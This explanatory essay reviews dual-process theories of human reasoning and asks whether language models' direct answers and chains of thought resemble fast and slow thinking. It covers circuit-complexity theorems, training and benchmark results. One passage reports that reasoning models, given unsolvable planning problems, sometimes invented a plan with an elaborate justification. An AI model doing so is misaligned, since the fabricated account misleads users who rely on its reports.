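Much of that evidence comes from studies of belief bias, people's tendency to accept an argument because they believe its conclusion. In 1983 Evans and two colleagues asked people whether the conclusions of arguments followed from the premises. The table gives an example of each kind of argument and the share of people who accepted that kind, combined over three experiments.

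| Kind of argument | Example of a conclusion | Accepted as valid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and believable | Some highly trained dogs are not police dogs | 89% |
| Valid but unbelievable | Some vitamin tablets are not nutritional | 56% |
| Invalid but believable | Some addictive things are not cigarettes | 71% |
| Invalid and unbelievable | Some millionaires are not rich people | 10% |

Both logic and belief affected the answers. On average, people accepted valid arguments 32 percentage points more often than invalid ones, and believable conclusions 47 points more often than unbelievable ones.

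Kruglanski and Gigerenzer saw the conflict between belief and logic as only a conflict between two rules. Evans and Stanovich conceded that the conflict by itself shows only two influences on people's answers, which could both belong to one process. They put more weight on what happens when researchers make deliberation difficult, by giving people very little time or making them remember something else as they reason. People then rely more on belief and less on logic. If the task had simply become harder, they should have made more random errors, which would have weakened both influences.

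Evans and Stanovich also cite evidence that people with higher cognitive ability resist belief bias better, but only when researchers tell them to reason logically. In brain-imaging studies, regions of the right prefrontal cortex associated with executive control are active when people override their beliefs.

A single-process theorist can reply that people under pressure fall back on an easier rule, such as "accept what sounds true". Evans and Stanovich find this implausible, partly because most people can explain how they reached a correct answer but nobody explains a wrong one by citing belief bias. This is some evidence against the reply, but people might follow an easy rule without noticing it. The brain scans are also hard to interpret, because a more demanding use of the same process could require additional regions. The experiments with time pressure and memory tasks are good evidence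 that logical reasoning on these problems often needs resources that belief-based answers do not. Whether that amounts to two kinds of thinking depends partly on how large a difference someone requires before calling it a difference in kind.

### De Neys's argument against exclusivity

De Neys objects to the assumption that intuition cannot produce the answer thought to require deliberation. In the marble problem, that assumption would mean that people can compare the two proportions only by deliberating. He applies his criticism to both single-process and dual-process theories, and treats the number of processes as a separate issue.

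Theories of moral judgement often assume that one choice is intuitive and the opposite choice takes deliberation. In the best-known theory, people intuitively refuse to kill one person to save five, and can accept it only by deliberating. Theories of cooperation disagree about whether people are intuitively selfish or intuitively generous, but they agree that the opposite choice takes deliberation.

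Exclusivity applies to problems in which a tempting answer clashes with the supposedly deliberate one. It does not mean that intuition is always wrong, since nobody doubts that an educated adult can answer 2 + 2 intuitively.

De Neys's theoretical argument builds on his objection to Kahneman, that people cannot use deliberation to decide when to start deliberating. If exclusivity were true, people could only notice by deliberating that the correct answer conflicts with the intuitive one. Some theorists have suggested that a low-effort kind of deliberation checks for this conflict. De Neys replies that if low-effort deliberation can produce the correct answer, that answer never required much effort, and if it can't, it has nothing to compare with the intuitive answer. Other theorists propose that both processes run all the time, but then people would waste effort on easy questions and would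 have to wait for deliberation before they could be sure that it agreed with intuition.

Frankish agrees that exclusivity is false but thinks this argument is too strong. In De Neys's own model, people can also start deliberating because they have only one weak intuition, or none. Deliberation could therefore sometimes begin even if exclusivity were true, so the case against exclusivity depends heavily on experiments.

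### Right answers within three seconds

In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) ran four experiments with a total of 419 people. They used the two-response procedure, in which people give a quick first answer and then an unhurried second one. In the traditional account, people who eventually solve a trick problem should usually start with a wrong answer and correct it.

Half of the problems were about probability. In one, participants were told that a study included 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and that a person picked from it at random was "strong". They had to judge whether this person was more likely to be an engineer or a boxer. The description suggests a boxer, but there are 199 engineers for every boxer. Bago and De Neys counted "engineer" as correct because "boxer" would be the better answer only if "strong" fit boxers more than 199 times as often as engineers. The other half were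 short logical arguments (syllogisms) in which belief could conflict with logic.

The experiments differed in how they discouraged people from deliberating before the first answer:

- In the first experiment, the researchers only told people to give the first answer that came to mind.
- In the second, people had three seconds. The researchers chose this limit after another group took an average of 2.9 seconds on the probability problems and 2.6 on the syllogisms just to read them and click on an option.
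- In the third, people had to remember a pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid while they gave the first answer.
- The fourth combined the three-second limit with the dot pattern.

The table shows the averages for the trick problems across all four experiments.

| First answer | Second answer | Probability problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right | Right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
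| Wrong | Right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Some of the results fit the traditional account. People most often gave a wrong answer and kept it, and some corrected a mistake. But when the second answer was right, the first had already been right in 75% of cases for the probability problems and 88% for the syllogisms. Making deliberation harder did not reduce the share of people who were right both times. On the syllogisms, that share was 35% with instructions alone and 50% with both the time limit and the dot pattern.

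Guessing can explain some of the quick right answers, because each problem had only two options. Control problems, in which the tempting answer was the right one, allow a rough estimate of how many. First answers to the control problems were wrong about 8% of the time for probability and 23% for syllogisms. If all of those errors were unlucky guesses, lucky guesses should account for about the same percentages of first answers to the trick problems. First answers to the trick problems were right 33% of the time for probability and 46% for syllogisms. On these assumptions, guessing might explain about a quarter of the quick right answers to the probability problems and half of those to the syllogisms.

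De Neys notes that two-response studies of other classic problems, as well as of moral choices and cooperation, have found the same pattern.

### Objections to the evidence

Three seconds may still be enough for a little deliberation, since 2.9 seconds was the average reading time and some people read faster. De Neys admits that researchers can never completely rule this out, because no dual-process theory specifies how many seconds or how much mental load separates intuition from deliberation. Defenders of exclusivity can always say that the restrictions were too mild, so De Neys concludes that experiments can't strictly falsify exclusivity, though they can show that it has little support. He adds that researchers originally used the same kinds of restrictions to argue for exclusivity, so its defenders can't easily dismiss them now.

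A second objection is that De Neys has refuted only the strongest version of the assumption. Dewey (2023), in *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, distinguishes between generating an answer and selecting it. In the bat-and-ball problem, both 10 cents and 5 cents might come to mind intuitively, but choosing 5 cents might still take deliberation. De Neys's argument about how deliberation starts would not rule out this weaker version, because intuition could detect a conflict between the two answers without being able to choose the right one.

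This saves exclusivity in principle, but it doesn't fit Bago and De Neys's results well, because their participants selected the right answer within seconds rather than just having it in mind. Dewey accepts that such results show researchers are often wrong about which answers people select intuitively, and recommends the weaker claim that some answers are more likely to come from deliberation. The experiments allow a rough test of that claim. People were right 33% of the time at first and 40% after thinking on the trick problems about probability, and 46% and 48% on the syllogisms. Deliberation made the right answer slightly more likely in both cases, but the difference is too small to show how a particular person reached it.

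The weaker claim matters in practice because researchers who compare intuition with deliberation, for instance by scanning people's brains, first have to sort answers into those two groups. If a third or more of the answers classed as deliberate are intuitive, the comparison doesn't properly separate intuition from deliberation.

The developmental psychologist Roman Feiman agrees with De Neys about exclusivity but argues, in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence* (2023), that tasks that set one process against another reveal little about how either works alone. Feiman compares using them to studying how people walk by attaching heavy weights to their ankles, then wrongly concluding that those who fall over can't walk. Similarly, someone who says "boxer" may understand probability well and give a better answer when no stereotype interferes.

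This is a serious problem for anyone who infers from such mistakes that intuition cannot handle logic. It is less of a problem for the finding that many people answer correctly at once, because they do so despite the competing stereotype. But Feiman also has a point against De Neys, who suggests that people acquire logical intuitions by practising a principle until it becomes automatic. Showing that adults have such an intuition when a stereotype competes with it does not show how they acquired it. To find that out, researchers would have to follow people as they learn.

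### Whether thinking longer helps

If most errors came from a failure to deliberate, making people deliberate should prevent many of them. In 2020, Lawson, Larrick and Soll ran one of the largest tests of this, giving 1,706 people a range of classic problems. They found only equivocal evidence of a small benefit from getting people to think slowly. According to De Neys, people in the study got 62% of the problems right under normal conditions and 52% when restrictions limited deliberation. So deliberation matters, but people still solved about half of the problems without much of it.

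Beucler and De Neys also say that telling people to "stop and think" helps only a little. Paying people for correct answers does not help much either, even when the sums are very high, and it makes them do worse on some kinds of problem. This suggests that laziness is not the main reason for their mistakes.

In *Thinking in Vain*, Beucler and colleagues (2026) gave 151 people problems like the one about engineers and boxers. They varied the size of the groups and the strength of the stereotype, which they measured with large language models. For most people, a single signal could account for their choices, their confidence and how long they took. This signal combined group size with the stereotype but weighted the stereotype far too heavily.

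The researchers described this with an evidence accumulation model, similar to those that Purcell and colleagues tested. A more careful person sets the boundaries for the two answers further away, and so thinks longer. In the simplest model of this kind, the chance of choosing the correct answer is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2va))

Here v is the average direction and strength of the evidence, a is the distance to each boundary, and the random noise is set to a standard size. The invented values below show why thinking longer can fail.

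| Distance to the boundary (a) | Chance of a right answer if the evidence favours it (v = 0.5) | Chance of a right answer if the evidence favours the lure (v = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |

Extra caution helps when the evidence favors the correct answer, though each further increase helps less. When the stereotype dominates, a more careful person is even more likely to choose the lure, because waiting gives the misleading evidence more time to build up.

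This fits the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, in which thinking longer did little to help the most biased people. *Thinking in Vain* reports the full analysis, with data from 2,428 people. The researchers conclude that people often think too briefly about problems where more thought would help, and too long about the others.

The meta-analysis does not show what would happen if biased people were made to think longer. If the participants chose how long to think, as people do in standard two-response experiments, those who took longest may have been the most confused. The experiments with instructions and payment avoid this problem because the researchers decide who receives each, and they also found little benefit. None of these studies shows that deliberation is useless. Someone who has never learned algebra may spend an hour on the bat-and-ball problem without solving it, while someone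 who knows algebra can check the answer in seconds. Beucler and De Neys therefore recommend helping people develop better intuitions, rather than only urging them to think more.

### Frankish's virtual System 2

Frankish agrees with De Neys that intuition starts and stops deliberation, but thinks fast processes also produce the deliberation itself. On this view, slow thinking consists of consciously handling symbols such as words, numerals and diagrams, on paper or in the imagination. This breaks a difficult problem into pieces small enough for intuition to solve.

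Multiplying 17 by 24 is a good illustration. Few people know the answer immediately, but many have learned to split the problem up:

1. They recall that 17 × 2 is 34, so 17 × 20 is 340.
2. They repeat "340" to themselves so as not to lose it.
3. They work out that 17 × 4 is 68.
4. They add 340 and 68 to get 408.

At each step of slow thinking, a fast process recognises a small problem and supplies an answer. The person says the answer in inner speech or writes it down, and hearing or seeing it prompts the next step. Frankish therefore calls System 2 a "virtual system". It has no machinery for reasoning apart from System 1, but uses working memory, language and perception to carry results from one step to the next.

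The theory explains several facts with few assumptions. Slow thinking strains working memory because people have to keep the words or images in mind. People can report their steps because the steps consist of things they have consciously said or pictured. The theory also fits the brain scans that Evans and Stanovich cite, since the regions that support working memory should be more active during slow thinking even if fast processes do the reasoning. The scans therefore can't refute Frankish by showing that there is a separate reasoning system.

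Frankish's view also suggests a more moderate position on exclusivity. Intuition can produce some answers that people once needed deliberation to find, such as a multiplication they have since memorised, but this does not mean it can produce every such answer in one step. Most people will never see at a glance that 17 × 24 is 408, although each part of the calculation is easy.

The theory is weakest at explaining how people choose the next step. On a familiar problem they can follow a procedure they learned at school, but on a new one they must decide how to divide it up, which is often the hardest part. If fast processes do this too, they must be much more capable than the popular picture of System 1 suggests. Frankish proposes that these processes track uncertainty and whether continuing is worth the effort, but this is a sketch of a possible mechanism, with no experiments of its own to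 support it.

### What most of them accept

Despite these disputes, most of those involved agree that some thinking uses a lot of working memory and some uses very little. Evans and Stanovich use this difference to define the two types, and Frankish explains it by the need to keep symbols in mind. De Neys defines deliberation as thinking that takes more time and effort. Even Melnikoff and Bargh treat efficiency as a real feature of mental processes, though they deny that it predicts whether a process is conscious or intentional. Single-process theorists can also accept the difference if it is one of degree.

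Most also accept that a fast answer is not necessarily wrong. Evans and Stanovich list the opposite belief among the common fallacies about their theory. In their view, the quality of an intuition depends largely on the environment. They call an environment benign if it contains useful cues that people have practised using extensively, and nobody is trying to exploit those who rely on them. It is hostile if the cues are misleading or someone has arranged them for their own benefit, as supermarkets do with their floor layouts.

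## The case that language models think fast and slow

People who compare AI with fast and slow thinking have made two claims. The older one is that neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, supply only intuition, so deliberation has to come from somewhere else. The newer one is that a language model, itself a neural network, can also deliberate by writing a chain of thought. Both groups treat an answer given without a chain of thought as something like intuition.

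### Neural networks as intuition without deliberation

Kahneman compared AI to System 1 before most people had heard of language models. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat a champion of the board game Go. *Why Daniel Kahneman Is Really Excited About AI* (Leaf, 2017) describes a gathering the following January where Kahneman said that Go depends much more on intuition than chess does, and that AI "seems to be mimicking intuitive skills in System 1." This impressed him because he thought deliberation, which works more by logic, was much easier to program.

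In his 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Kahneman added that early AI researchers had tried to model reasoning with moderate success, but that reasoning alone doesn't achieve much. He thought deep learning had achieved far more but had no System 2. Fridman mentioned that the AI researcher Yann LeCun expected deep learning's pattern matching to start looking like System 2 eventually, without a major change in how the networks are built. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, held a view closer to Kahneman's. In his 2019 lecture "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning", he argued that existing networks were good at intuitive tasks and that researchers needed new methods for deliberate ones.

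Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, called language models a "giant pseudo System 1". They pointed out that a model takes the same time to produce a token however hard the question is. Deciding whether a theorem follows from a set of premises takes far longer in some cases than in others, and no procedure can settle every case within a time fixed in advance. If asked to reply only "yes" or "no", a model replies equally fast every time, so it can't always have worked out the answer.

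This argument is good for direct answers but much weaker for chains of thought, because a model can write ten tokens or ten thousand before it answers. Kambhampati and colleagues dismissed this possibility in a footnote, saying that a chain of thought essentially changes the question. But if the model writes the extra text itself, changing the question is part of the model's own work.

They also had experimental evidence. GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems in Blocksworld, a set of simple planning problems about stacking blocks. When the researchers disguised the same problems by renaming the objects and actions, it solved one. An ordinary planning program does equally well with any names, so they concluded that GPT-4 was probably retrieving plans that looked about right instead of working them out.

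*Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* (Sun, 2024) drew a similar conclusion from ways that models resembled people. For example, in a test of predicting other people's false beliefs, one model answered correctly 74.5% of the time and people 82.7%. Sun proposed combining language models with a separate, explicit process that manipulates symbols by precise rules. Guido Gronchi and Axel Perini, as well as Samuel Bellini-Leite, have also proposed adding a second process to make up for the weaknesses of language models.

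One of Sun's two processes is approximate and spreads information across a network, while the other is precise and uses symbols. Speed is not the main difference, so a longer answer would not count as deliberation just because it took more time. But a chain of thought consists of symbols, such as words and numerals, so Sun's distinction leaves open whether a network could carry out the symbolic process by writing.

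### From step-by-step prompts to reasoning models

The newer claim started with changes to the prompt, the text a user gives the model. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) describes two early methods. Jason Wei and colleagues included worked examples in the prompt, and Takeshi Kojima and colleagues told the model to think step by step.

Kambhampati and colleagues found that prompts did little for planning. Reasoning models brought much larger improvements. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) gave the same planning problems to an early version of OpenAI's o1 and to R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

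| Model | Blocksworld problems solved | Disguised problems solved | Cost per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 of 600 | 1 of 600 | $1.80 |
| o1-preview | 587 of 600 | 317 of 600 | $42.12 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 582 of 600 | 256 of 600 | $2.07 |

The disguised problems matter most here, because familiar names could not have led the models to familiar plans. GPT-4's failure on these problems had been some of the best evidence that language models could only retrieve plans, and the new models solved many of them. However, the new models still did much worse on disguised problems than on ordinary ones, and they made mistakes on larger problems. When a problem had no solution, they sometimes invented a plan and an elaborate justification for it. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the chain of thought, since the new models differ from GPT-4 in other ways.

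Researchers in industry now often describe the change in Kahneman's terms. *AI shifts toward 'slow thinking' as agent era approaches* (Lee, July 2026) reported that Ed Chi, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, saw the move from System 1 towards the deeper reasoning of System 2 as AI's next milestone.

### Why written steps add something

A chain of thought lets a model take more steps in sequence, with each step depending on the one before. This is the best reason to think it is more than a long answer.

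Four people can do four separate multiplications at the same time, but nobody can add up the results until they finish. Adding more people speeds up the multiplications, but the addition still has to wait. Computer scientists call work that has to wait for earlier results serial computation.

A forward pass can do many calculations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. Each layer uses results from the layer below, so a calculation in a 40-layer model can pass through at most 40 layers before the model produces a token. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer input as making the computation wider but not deeper.

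Take 34 × 27. A model that answers directly might work like this:

1. Some layers work out four products at once: 30 × 20 = 600, 30 × 7 = 210, 4 × 20 = 80 and 4 × 7 = 28.
2. Later layers add these up. The units give 8. The tens give 1 + 8 + 2 = 11, so the model has to keep a 1 and carry a 1. The hundreds give 6 + 2 + 1 = 9.
3. The last layer gives "918" the highest score.

A real model may use a different method. It may also have memorised the answer, since there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers.

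With a chain of thought, the model can write the intermediate results:

1. 34 × 20 = 680
2. 34 × 7 = 238
3. 680 + 238 = 918

By the third line, only an addition is left. If the model has L layers and writes T tokens, including the answer, information can go through up to T × L layers in sequence. A 40-layer model that writes 20 tokens can pass information through up to 800 layers, compared with 40 if it answers directly in one token.

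The internal results that a model keeps from earlier passes can't replace the written number. If the model computes 680 in layer 30, only the layers above 30 can use that internal result in later passes. Once the model writes "680", the number becomes input to the first layer, so all 40 layers can use it. In this limited sense, written tokens are like a person's working memory during mental arithmetic, because they hold a result until a later step needs it.

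### What the theorems prove

The computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal turned this argument into theorems about transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), they compared a single forward pass with a circuit of simple gates. Some gates check whether all of their inputs are on, some whether any input is on, and others whether a majority are on. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through from input to output.

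They proved that circuits of fixed depth can do everything that a transformer can do in one pass. The number of gates in these circuits grows only polynomially with the input's length, which means no faster than some fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists call the problems that these circuits can solve TC⁰. The proof works because a small circuit of fixed depth can reproduce each layer, and the number of layers doesn't change with the input.

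The theorem assumes that the numbers inside the model have limited precision. The number of digits may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, which is enough to record a position in the text. Without this limit, a model could in theory pack unlimited information into a single number, which no real computer can do.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, then asked what happens when a transformer can write tokens before answering. The result depends on how the number of those tokens grows with the input length n.

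| Tokens written before the answer | Example for n = 1,000 | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | About 10 | At most slightly more |
| In proportion to n | 1,000 | Any problem that requires keeping track of a fixed number of possible states, one input token at a time |
| Any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time |

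The last row covers a wide range of problems, including many that almost certainly lie outside TC⁰, such as solving systems of linear equations exactly. A short chain adds very little, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no specific problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) later showed that allowing even slightly more steps strictly increases what transformers can compute.

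The proofs of what a chain of thought makes possible use a slightly idealised transformer. In it, each attention head (a part that collects information from earlier tokens) gives equal weight to the tokens it selects and ignores the rest, and the network rescales its internal numbers differently from a standard transformer. The proofs also show only that suitable settings for the network exist, not that training will find them.

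The claim that a single pass is weaker also assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe this, but *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that nobody has proved it. If it is false, fixed-depth circuits could solve everything in the last row of the table, and the theorems would no longer show that a chain of thought adds anything at that level.

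Finally, the limit on a single pass applies only to long enough inputs, so it doesn't prevent a model from answering 34 × 27 directly. Multiplication is in TC⁰ even for very long numbers, because a shallow circuit can compute the partial products all at once and add them in a fixed number of stages. Yet *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) found that models trained in the ordinary way failed to connect digits far apart in the two numbers. A model trained differently learned to store partial products internally and retrieve them later. So a model may need written steps because training did not teach it a shorter method, even when one exists.

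### Problems that need a chain

Keeping track of a shuffle is a better example of serial work than multiplication. Suppose someone repeatedly rearranges five cups in a row. A person can follow by noting the order after every move. A shortcut is to combine the moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until only one is left. With 128 moves this takes seven rounds, because 2⁷ = 128. Each doubling of the number of moves adds a round, so a network with a fixed number of layers would eventually have too few layers. If fixed-depth circuits are as weak as most computer scientists believe, no other shortcut would let such a network track shuffles of any length.

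He and colleagues tested small transformers on a version of this problem with 60 possible rearrangements, so a random guess is right about 1.7% of the time. Most of the models had four layers and were given 8 to 128 moves. Models that learned to write the current arrangement after every move were always right. When the researchers erased this text just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Models that wrote no steps did well on short sequences and failed on long ones, and those with more layers could handle longer sequences.

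He and colleagues also proved that if a task is serial enough, any transformer needs the content of its chain of thought to solve it, regardless of how it was trained. Filler tokens can't replace that content, because they let the model do more work at once but don't carry results from one step to the next.

They then tested open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Erasing the chain of thought reduced accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its tokens reduced accuracy as much, but shuffling its sentences barely reduced it.

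This last result is little evidence of how much the order of the sentences mattered during the reasoning, because the researchers shuffled them after the model had finished writing, when one of them usually contained the answer already. The large drop after erasure shows that these models could not solve most of the problems in a single pass. Another transformer might still be able to, since nobody knows how much of MATH-500 or AIME a shallow circuit could solve.

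Researchers can also estimate how many dependent steps a particular model could carry out in sequence without writing anything readable. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates upper limits for Google's Gemma 3 models. Any sequence longer than a model's limit has to go through the chain of thought.

If the usual assumptions hold, a model can solve some problems with a chain of thought that it could not solve in one pass, so the comparison with fast and slow thinking is about more than speed. Which problems need a chain of thought depends on the model, because one with more layers can handle longer problems directly.

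### Slow thinking as repeated fast thinking

In Frankish's theory, slow thinking consists of repeated cycles of intuition and doesn't require a separate reasoning system. On this view, the comparison doesn't fail just because a language model uses one network for both direct answers and chains of thought. In the multiplication example, each line is easy enough for the model to complete quickly, and writing it down sets up the next one.

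*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea further by describing people as if they had a language model in their heads. In this theory, a person acts by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. Fast thinking is an immediate response or a short chain of thought, and slow thinking is a long chain of thought. Given the bat-and-ball problem, the pattern-completing network might immediately produce "10 cents", or it might write two equations and arrive at 5 cents.

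The theory also offers an explanation of conflict detection. The network may give high probabilities to both "10 cents" and the start of an equation, which leaves it uncertain how to continue. Leibo and colleagues measure this with entropy, which is low when one continuation is much more likely than the others and high when several are about equally likely. For continuations with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is:

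H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

If "10 cents" has a probability of 0.9 and the equation has a probability of 0.1, H is about 0.47. If both have a probability of 0.5, H is 1. H resembles De Neys's measure of uncertainty, which is also highest when two competing answers are equally strong. Leibo and colleagues see deliberation as a habit people have learned for such situations.

They use the same idea to explain why remembering a list of digits makes it harder to deliberate. The digits keep interrupting the chain of thought, but a short response can finish before they interrupt it. With enough practice, a sequence of steps becomes part of the network, and the person no longer has to go through it deliberately.

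The theory shows that a single mechanism could account for much of psychologists' evidence about two types of thinking. But Leibo and colleagues assumed that people work like language models, so their theory isn't independent evidence of the similarity. To support the comparison, it would have to predict something about human thinking that other theories don't.

### How training can favour thinking

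Developers usually reward a reasoning model only for a correct final answer, so the steps before the answer just delay the reward. Hanna and Corrado studied when reinforcement learning would favour those steps anyway.

They distinguish actions that affect the outside world and can earn a reward from what they call thought actions, which change only the model's internal state. A language model's chain of thought consists of thought actions, while its final answer is an action that can earn a reward. A discount makes later rewards worth slightly less than earlier ones.

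They proved that training will select a thought action only if the model can expect more reward after the thought than before it. The improvement also has to outweigh the delay. If a correct answer is worth 1 and each token of delay multiplies its value by γ, then k tokens of thought are worthwhile when:

γᵏ × (chance of success after thinking) > (chance of success now)

Suppose γ is 0.99 and a model can raise its chance of success from 5% to 96% by writing 20 tokens. The left side is 0.99²⁰ × 0.96, or about 0.79, which is far more than 0.05, so thinking is worthwhile. If the model already answered correctly 90% of the time without thinking, the same 20 tokens would not be worth writing.

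In one experiment, Hanna and Corrado asked 11 small language models to add five four-digit numbers, either directly or after text containing the partial sums. All 11 did better with the extra text, and one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, went from 5% to 96%. However, the researchers supplied the partial sums, which left the model with only one addition to do. The experiment therefore shows that models can use intermediate results, but it didn't test whether they can produce them.

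Training also works only if some of the things a model might write would improve its answers, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Hanna and Corrado showed this with a simple agent on a five-by-five grid. They first trained it on examples that paired the symbol A with moving to one corner and B with moving to the opposite corner. They then rewarded it for visiting both corners in order, which it had not learned to do. An agent that could output the symbols learned much faster than one that couldn't. It output A, went to the first corner, then output B and went to the second. Agents without the earlier training learned nothing.

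Kambhampati and colleagues make a similar point about language models. The original model has to solve a problem at least occasionally, or there will be no successful attempt to reinforce. More attempts won't help if it never succeeds, but if it succeeds 2% of the time, 64 independent attempts have roughly a 73% chance (1 − 0.98⁶⁴) of including at least one success.

In Hanna and Corrado's framework, an ideal agent would never think, because it would already know the best action and thinking would only delay the reward. This fits how practice turns slow human thinking into fast thinking. But the result assumes that the agent can learn the best action for every situation. If the theorems' assumptions hold, a transformer can't do this for long serial problems, so it would still need a chain of thought even after perfect training.

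Rewarding correct answers teaches models to write text that makes a correct answer more likely, but that text need not describe a sensible argument. Kambhampati and colleagues suspect that this training gradually turns reasoning into retrieval, as the model learns to produce the kinds of solutions that a checking program has accepted before.

### Reasoning as an ability and as a process

Language models can now prove mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The technology publication The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July, someone using an Anthropic model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. In a July 2026 post called "A digestion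 of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample", the mathematician Terence Tao judged it very unlikely that anyone would have found the counterexample by brute force.

The claim that language models cannot reason is false if it is about ability. Kahneman's remark about deep learning may have been fair in 2020, and a single forward pass still has the limits that Kambhampati and colleagues described in 2024, but neither accurately describes what a current model can do when it writes thousands of tokens.

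Simple retrieval doesn't explain these results either, because nobody had written the solutions down before. A defender of the retrieval view could say that the models recalled many familiar techniques and combined them in a new way. But mathematicians also rely on familiar techniques, and finding the right combination is a large part of what people mean by reasoning.

The results are much weaker evidence about whether the process resembles human deliberation. A pocket calculator also gets 918 for 34 × 27 without deliberating. To compare the processes, researchers have to look at the mistakes models make, what their written steps do, and whether they notice when something has gone wrong.

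## The case that the comparison misleads

Researchers disagree about which of the two systems a language model resembles. Kambhampati and colleagues (2024), in a paper on planning, call language models a "giant pseudo System 1" because the models take the same time to produce every token. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls them "System 2 machines" because they produce their tokens one after another. Roitman reserves "System 1" for programs that make a simple decision, such as whether an email is spam, in one pass or a few.

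Both observations about the models are correct. The labels conflict because Kambhampati and colleagues based theirs on one feature of the two systems and Roitman used another. This is the most serious problem with the comparison, because each label implies a whole set of features and a model has only some of them.

### Six features of fast and slow thinking

The table shows how far six features apply to a language model. *Deliberate reasoning is not affected by language* lists four of them as typical, and the other two are working memory and bias.

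| Feature | Direct answer as fast thinking | Chain of thought as slow thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Applies: the answer takes one pass or a few | Applies: the chain can take thousands of passes |
| Effort | No clear meaning: a hard question takes no more computation per pass than an easy one | No clear meaning: a longer chain costs more, but its length is a poor guide to difficulty |
| Working memory | Applies in part: the model writes no intermediate results, but it can use everything in the prompt | Applies in part: the text holds intermediate results, but it has far more room than a person's working memory |
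| Automaticity | Applies: the model answers whenever it gets a prompt | Fails: each token of the chain follows just as automatically |
| Awareness | No clear meaning | No clear meaning: readable steps need not be conscious ones |
| Bias | Fails as a rule: many direct answers are right | Fails as a rule: a long chain can end in a wrong answer |

Effort is especially hard to compare between people and models. Researchers can't measure a model's effort by pupil size, as they can with people, and a model does roughly the same amount of computation in every pass. The obvious candidate for a measure of its effort is therefore the number of tokens it writes.

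To test this candidate, Kambhampati and colleagues trained a transformer on records of a search program solving complicated mazes. On new mazes of the same kind, the length of the model's chain seemed to reflect how hard the maze was. Then they gave it a grid with no walls, which the search program solves in very few steps. The model often wrote an extremely long chain, in many cases until it reached its length limit, and still failed.

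This model was trained only on mazes, so a general-purpose model might cope better with an easy problem in an unfamiliar form. People can also spend a long time on such problems. But the experiment shows that we can't infer from a long chain alone that a problem was hard or that the model worked on it productively.

Automaticity is another difficulty for the comparison. At AI Debate 2, an online event in December 2020, Kahneman said the main difference between the systems was that System 1 is "something that happens to you", while System 2 is "something that you do", according to the transcript in HackerNoon's *Artificial Intelligence Drawing Inspiration From Human Capabilities*. It is hard to say what would count as a model doing something in this sense, because a user's instruction or a developer's setting often determines whether it writes a chain of thought, and training determines what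 the chain is like.

There is no accepted test of whether a language model is conscious of anything. Psychologists can use a weaker standard of awareness by asking whether people can report the steps they took. A chain of thought looks like such a report, but it may not accurately describe the steps the model took.

A defender of the comparison can reply that these features don't always occur together in people either. Evans and Stanovich define slow thinking mainly by its use of working memory, so a chain of thought could count because it stores results that later steps need, even if it is neither effortful nor conscious.

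With this reply, the comparison still holds but implies much less. When someone says that a person thought about a problem slowly, listeners reasonably assume that the person made an effort and had some doubt about the first answer. A long chain of thought shows only that the model could do more steps in sequence.

### What Kahneman included in System 1

The organisers' page for *AI Debate 2* (2020) lists Kahneman's talk under the title "System 1 is not non-symbolic". He objected to the idea that intuition is a simple mechanism dealing only in associations. In his view, System 1 includes language, since intuitive thoughts come in words, and any advanced skill a person can perform automatically. He also said it "holds a representation of the world", which allows "something that resembles the simulation of the world."

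Kahneman used surprise to argue that common sense and causality belong to System 1. Most events are neither expected nor surprising, because people automatically accept them as normal continuations of what came before. An abnormal event surprises them immediately, without deliberation, so they must already have some grasp of what normally causes what.

In *Thoughts on AI Debate 2*, the blogger gigasquid took this to mean that human intuition covers much more than the AI systems people were comparing it to. Bouchard's *Third Wave of AI* reports a similar view from Francesca Rossi's team at IBM, who thought machine learning lacked the basic notions of causality and common sense that human intuition has.

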